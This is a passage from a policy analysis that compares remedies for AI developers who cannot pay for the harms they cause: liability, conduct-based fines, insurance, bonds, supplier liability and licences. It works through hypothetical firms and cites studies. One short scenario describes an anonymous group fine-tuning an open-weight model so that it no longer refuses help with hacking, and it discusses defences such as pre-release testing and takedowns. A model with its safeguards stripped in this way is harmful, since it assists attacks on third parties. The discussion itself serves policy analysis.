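A developer needs a remedy beyond strict liability if its owners have too little to lose from an accident. The minimum they must stand to lose is the yearly cost of a precaution divided by how much it reduces the chance of an accident. For the hypothetical firm, this is $60m. If the owners have less than the minimum at stake, five questions narrow the choice of remedy.

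### Five questions to ask

1. Are the victims customers or third parties? For informed customers, a duty to publish test results may be enough. Research that Trout reviews suggests that liability generally does less for safety when the victims are customers, but matters more when they cannot see a product's risks. An assessor should therefore treat children, and anyone else who cannot judge the product, as third parties.

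2. Can anyone observe the developer's care? If inspectors can, a conduct-based fine is usually the cheapest way to secure a precaution. If an insurer can, compulsory insurance also makes the firm pay for the risk that remains. If nobody can, the law should limit or charge for the scale of the business, such as the number of connected systems.

3. Is there a solvent company upstream? A supplier that sells access should be liable for what the developer cannot pay, up to a limit if it cannot see the developer's care. If a rich company hired the developer, Pommey's results favour penalising that company. A supplier that gives its weights away needs safety rules before release instead. If no solvent company stands upstream, insurance has to do more.

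4. Can the authorities identify and reach the firm? Fines and licences suit a company with a known address and managers. If its money may disappear, the law should require a deposit. If inspectors can find firms that victims cannot trace, safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits. *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit* concludes that regulation is better when firms differ widely in their chance of being sued but not much in the harm they could do. If nobody can find the firm, the law has to act through suppliers and hosting sites.

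5. Could the harm exceed what any insurer will cover? Specialist AI policies stop at $25m to $50m, and CSIS reports that even OpenAI is reportedly limited to about $300m of cover. If the harm is within the available limit, the law can require insurance for all of it. If not, a licence can restrict the product until the largest possible accident is affordable, or make a supplier's backing a condition of operating.

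An assessor can stop after the first question if informed customers bear all the harm, but must answer all five for the invented firm. Its agent harms strangers, inspectors can check the agent's permissions, and the supplier of its open-weight model has no control over it. The authorities can reach the firm, but insurers will not cover $200m. These answers favour a required precaution, enforced by a fine or licence, together with as much insurance as insurers will sell.

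### The invented firm under each remedy

The figures below ignore bankruptcy costs and assume that the firm bears the full $100,000 cost of a licence. Premiums and supplier charges are fair unless the table gives another price.

| Remedy | Takes care? | Operates? | Who pays for a $200m accident | Firm's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability or negligence | No | Yes | Firm $5m, victims $195m | $50,000 |
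| Harm-based fine as well | No | Yes | Firm $5m, victims $195m | $50,000 |
| Shareholder liability, one founder with $1m | No | Yes | Firm and founder $6m, victims $194m | $60,000 |
| $1m conduct-based fine, 27.5% of breaches caught | Yes | Yes | Firm $5m, victims $195m | $325,000 |
| The same fine, with a $1.5m deposit | Yes | Yes | Firm $5m, victims $195m | $445,000 |
| Licence, more than 5.5% of breaches caught | Yes | Yes | Firm $5m, victims $195m | $425,000 |
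| $60m of assets, held at a net cost of 2% | Yes | Yes | Firm $60m, victims $140m | $1.8m |
| $60m cash deposit at 8% | – | No | – | $5.4m if it stayed open |
| $60m of assets plus insurance, care visible | Yes | Yes | Insurer $55m, firm $5m, victims $140m | $600,000 |
| $200m of assets plus insurance, care visible | Yes | Yes | Insurer $195m, firm $5m | $1.3m |
| $200m of assets plus insurance, care hidden | No | Breaks even | Insurer $195m, firm $5m | $2m |
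| $200m of assets plus insurance, priced at 6% of the limit | – | No | – | Over $11.7m if it stayed open |
| Full supplier liability, care visible | Yes | Yes | Supplier $195m, firm $5m | $1.3m |
| Full supplier liability, care hidden | No | Breaks even | Supplier $195m, firm $5m | $2m |
| Full supplier liability, free open weights | No | Yes | Supplier $195m if a court can reach it, firm $5m | $50,000 |

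A conduct-based fine leads a firm to take the same precautions as full insurance would, at a quarter of the yearly cost to the firm, but third parties still bear the harm that occurs even when the firm takes care. A fine is therefore enough if a legislature only wants firms to take care. If it also wants to compensate victims and close businesses that do more harm than good, it needs a solvent party to cover the firm's liability.

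### Three more firms

Suppose a firm with $3m in assets sells an AI companion, largely to teenagers, and earns $1.5m a year. Each year there is a 20% chance that a user dies and a court awards the family $10m. Age checks, and staff who respond to signs of a crisis, would cost $400,000 a year and halve that chance. They would prevent $1m of expected harm a year but save the firm only $300,000, because it can lose no more than its $3m in assets, so it skips them.

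A modest remedy would be enough here. The firm would take care if it had only $4m at stake, and insurers already sell policies larger than the $10m needed to compensate the family in full. If the firm had full cover from an insurer that could observe how much care it took, it would spend $1.4m a year and stay open. An auditor can check much of that care by posing as a child and talking to the app.

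States have started with bans and audits. From January 2027, New York will prohibit a dozen features, such as claiming to be a real person, in companion chatbots that talk to children (Levy, 2026, *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids*). The attorney general can sue violators, who may have to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data. California will require developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit.

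The threat of closure should deter a firm with $3m, but destroying its data would also destroy much of what a buyer might pay for. Families would then collect less, which makes insurance more important. Safety rules matter too, because no payment can make up for a death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that using both rules and lawsuits may be best when compensation is incomplete and potential victims can affect their own exposure.

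A second firm has $8m and sells AI agents that place orders and change records in other companies' systems. It buys access to a closed model and earns $5m a year. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that a fault spreads between systems and does $2bn of damage to strangers. Approval steps and an emergency stop would cost $500,000 a year and halve that chance.

Even with those precautions, the business would cost society $5.5m a year, more than it earns. A fine would make the firm careful but let it keep operating at a net loss to society, and no insurer is likely to cover $2bn. A licence could limit how many systems the agents may reach, so that the largest accident would do $400m of damage. With care, the firm's total cost to society would then be $1.5m a year, so it would be worth keeping if it earned $3m under that limit.

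An insurer could cover $50m of the $400m, the supplier $342m, and the firm's own funds the remaining $8m. The fair premium and the supplier's charge would total $980,000 a year. But if the firm switched to an open-weight model on rented computers, no supplier would be watching its agents. The licence should therefore require the firm to get approval before changing its base model.

The firm's customers may have their own insurance. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for businesses that use agents. The policy, on sale from January 2027, applies in cases such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope, and may pay for resulting property damage.

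Suppose an anonymous group spends $2,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses to help with hacking, then publishes the weights under a false name and disappears. Nobody can sue, fine, insure or license the group.

Governments can still require suppliers to test, before release, how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. They can also require hosting sites to take down listed models, which slows their spread without stopping it. Installing security fixes faster protects potential victims whichever model an attacker uses. Public money could compensate the remaining victims, but Trout warns that a fund financed by a flat charge, like the American fund for oil spills, does not encourage care. He considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

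| Remedy | Where it fails for the companion app | For the agent seller | For the anonymous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Families may struggle to prove what caused a death | The firm can pay only $8m | Victims have nobody to sue |
| Conduct-based fine | A new feature may be harmful before any rule forbids it | A careful firm still does more harm than good | Inspectors cannot find the group |
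| Insurance | A policy may exclude suicide | Insurers will not cover $2bn | The group will not buy it |
| Bond | An affordable one pays little to a family | An affordable one is tiny beside the harm | The group will not post one |
| Supplier liability | The supplier may not know users' ages | It fails if the firm changes to open weights | The supplier cannot stop the group and may withhold useful models |
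| Licence | Review may delay safety improvements | Examiners may misjudge how far a fault can spread | The group will not apply |

### When remedies support each other

Firms that can pay may still need both liability and safety rules. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied firms that do not know how much care a court will demand under the negligence rule. Their working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), explains that these firms take too much care when the uncertainty is slight, because a little extra care greatly reduces the risk of losing in court, and too little when it is great, because extra care then hardly changes that risk.

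A minimum safety standard improves outcomes when firms would otherwise take too little care, but worsens them when firms already take too much. Courts have decided few AI cases, so uncertainty about liability is probably great and a standard is likely to help. As in Shavell's model, the standard should be lower than it would be without liability. The exception is harm for which no victim could win a lawsuit, because the standard alone must deter it.

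Kolstad and colleagues left out bankruptcy. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, examined firms with limited assets and challenged Shavell's conclusion that combining liability and regulation is generally best. Shavell had assumed that some firms escape lawsuits and that courts do not raise damages to compensate. Schmitz showed that if courts do raise damages and all firms have the same assets, combining the two is never better than using the more suitable one alone, which is regulation if the firms are poor and liability if they are rich.

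Combining a safety standard with liability can help when some firms are poor and others rich. The standard makes poor firms careful, while liability leads rich firms with unusually dangerous products to do more than the standard requires. Schmitz found that the best standard is then lower than it would be without liability, because a higher standard would needlessly burden rich firms whose products are fairly safe.

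He also noted that a standard could apply only to poor firms, though this might violate the principle of equal treatment. A law could achieve much the same by giving every developer a choice. The developer could either prove that it had enough assets, or enough insurance from an insurer that checks how careful it is, or accept a required precaution and inspections. The invented firm would choose the precaution and inspections, which would together cost it $325,000 a year, instead of $600,000 for the smallest sufficient insurance.

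Insurance and fines can also reinforce each other. Suppose the invented firm must buy $50m of cover at a fair price from an insurer that can see how careful it is. Taking care then saves the firm $250,000 in premiums and $25,000 in expected losses. The precaution costs $25,000 more than those savings. A $1m fine closes that gap if inspectors catch 2.5% of breaches, compared with 27.5% without insurance. The careful firm would spend $575,000 a year, and victims could collect $55m instead of $5m.

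A licensing inspector's report could also give an insurer the proof of care it needs, without a separate audit.

### When one remedy weakens another

Insurance can remove a fine's deterrent effect. Insurance Journal reports that Cowbell's policy may cover certain fines and penalties where the law permits. If an insurer paid the hypothetical firm's $1m fine, the owners would have little reason to avoid being fined. A law that relies on conduct-based fines should forbid insurance against them, while still requiring insurance for victims' losses.

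Protection from liability weakens insurance in turn. In November, officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). More disclosure would help insurers and inspectors. But if the protection excused the invented firm in half of accidents, the premium discount for care on its $50m policy would halve. Inspectors would then have to catch over 16% of breaches for a $1m fine to deter the firm. Barring victims from using the disclosed information in court would weaken deterrence less than excusing the harm itself.

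Premiums also reduce the profit an owner risks by losing a licence. If the invented firm bought full insurance at the premium for a careful firm, it would make $0.7m a year instead of $1.675m. If losing its licence cost it three years' profit, and the insurer did not check how careful it was, inspectors would have to catch 13% of careless firms instead of 5.5% to deter carelessness.

Weak safety rules for small developers can lead their suppliers to spend less on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supplier that builds a general AI model and a developer that adapts it. Both can invest in its safety, and they share the revenue. If a weak rule applies only to the developer, the supplier can cut its safety spending, knowing that the developer must meet the standard anyway.

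For example, suppose the supplier and the developer split revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in $4m. Adding one unit costs a company $1m, and costs rise with the square of the number it adds. With no rule, each company adds one unit, so the product has two. If a new rule requires the developer's product to reach 1.6, the supplier gains by adding nothing, because it saves $1m and loses only $0.8m of revenue. The developer then adds all 1.6 units and still makes a profit, so the rule reduces the product's safety from 2 units to 1.6.

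Requiring the supplier to add at least one unit would prevent this. Requiring 1.2 units would raise the product's safety to 2.2 and the companies' joint profit from $6m to nearly $6.4m. The result depends on customers paying for safety. Where only strangers benefit, the supplier may already have been spending little. Even so, the model supports placing duties on both companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it.

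### Would the rules protect large companies?

The main objection to all these remedies is that they would drive out small firms and leave the market to large ones, because many compliance costs are nearly the same whatever a firm's size. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites a 2021 estimate for the European Commission that a hypothetical company with 50 staff would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the AI Act. That would be at least a tenth of the company's earnings.

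The best evidence that such costs can keep firms out comes from privacy law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store and found that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led about a third of them to leave and halved the entry of new ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* adds that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, so the law also kept out some apps that people wanted.

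The study did not put a value on the gain in privacy, and the law applied to harmless apps as well as intrusive ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence against broad duties than against rules for a few dangerous products. The Texas bonding rule, for example, reduced the number of oil and gas operators far more than it reduced output.

Evidence on AI regulation itself is weaker. In a survey reported by the trade association KI Verband, half of AI startups expected the AI Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Companies that oppose a law have reason to exaggerate such plans. appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding between high-risk and low-risk German startups, but investors may not yet have accounted for the costs. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that generative AI mainly encourages small firms to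 enter the market. Their entry may offset some of the effect of regulation, but it also increases the number of firms that cannot pay for the harm they do.

Four replies to the objection have some force.

If requirements rise with the possible harm, a small firm can reduce its costs by restricting its product. The rule will still close some firms, including any like the invented one that earn less than $1.3m a year. Their apparent advantage over larger rivals comes from leaving strangers to bear the losses they cause. But the $1.3m figure leaves out what customers save through lower prices. If a firm that earned $1m also saved its customers $0.5m, closing it would be a mistake.

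An exemption for low-risk uses needs a simple test, such as whether the product can act on other people's systems. Otherwise, small firms will spend money finding out whether they qualify. In a study of German AI startups, appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 48% of 559 as low-risk and 25% as high-risk, but could not classify another 69 with confidence. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, but the figures are not directly comparable because the study judged each startup by its riskiest use, and startups had about four uses on average.

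Small developers could buy insurance as a pool. If 100 of them split the cost of a $100,000 inspection of their shared base model, each would pay $1,000. A pool would also address the worry, reported in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025), that small European companies will lose out if insurers take the lead on AI safety. Trout warns that if the law lets the largest companies insure themselves, the rest of the industry may be unable to get cover. The pool would still have to charge careless members more.

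A government could pay the fixed cost of licences, $4m a year for 40 firms, and still leave each firm to pay for its own risk. Subsidising premiums is more dangerous. If the state paid half the example firm's premium for full cover, the firm's yearly cost would fall from $1.3m to about $0.8m. A similar firm that earned only $1m a year would then stay open even though it cost society $1.3m.

The objection is therefore stronger against paperwork, fees and tests that cost every firm the same than against premiums that rise with risk. Exempting low-risk products and subsidising the fixed costs would address much of the objection.

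### Signs that a scheme is failing

Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a scheme works. Among 40 firms like the hypothetical one, a regulator would expect an accident every two and a half years if all were careless and every five years if all were careful. Near misses are more useful because they happen more often. If each firm's agent goes outside its permitted systems twice a year, the regulator should receive about 80 reports a year. A fall to 40 would be encouraging, provided inspectors checked the logs to confirm that firms had not stopped reporting.

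| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Firms have the required insurance, but it excludes the main risk | Insurers sell the cheapest policy that satisfies the law | List the harms that policies must cover |
| Careful and careless firms pay the same premium | Insurers do not inspect | Give insurers the inspectors' findings |
| Bond amounts have not changed for years | The law fixes them in dollars | Get new quotations every year |
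| Dangerous products move to new companies with few assets | Owners are using shell companies | License the managers and require deposits |
| Regulators impose fines but collect little | Owners withdraw the money first | Secure fines in advance |
| Suppliers spend less on safety after new rules for developers | The rules let suppliers leave the work to others | Set a minimum standard for suppliers too |
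| Small firms close but near misses do not fall | The rules burden harmless firms, or the danger has moved abroad | Narrow the rules and check foreign sellers |
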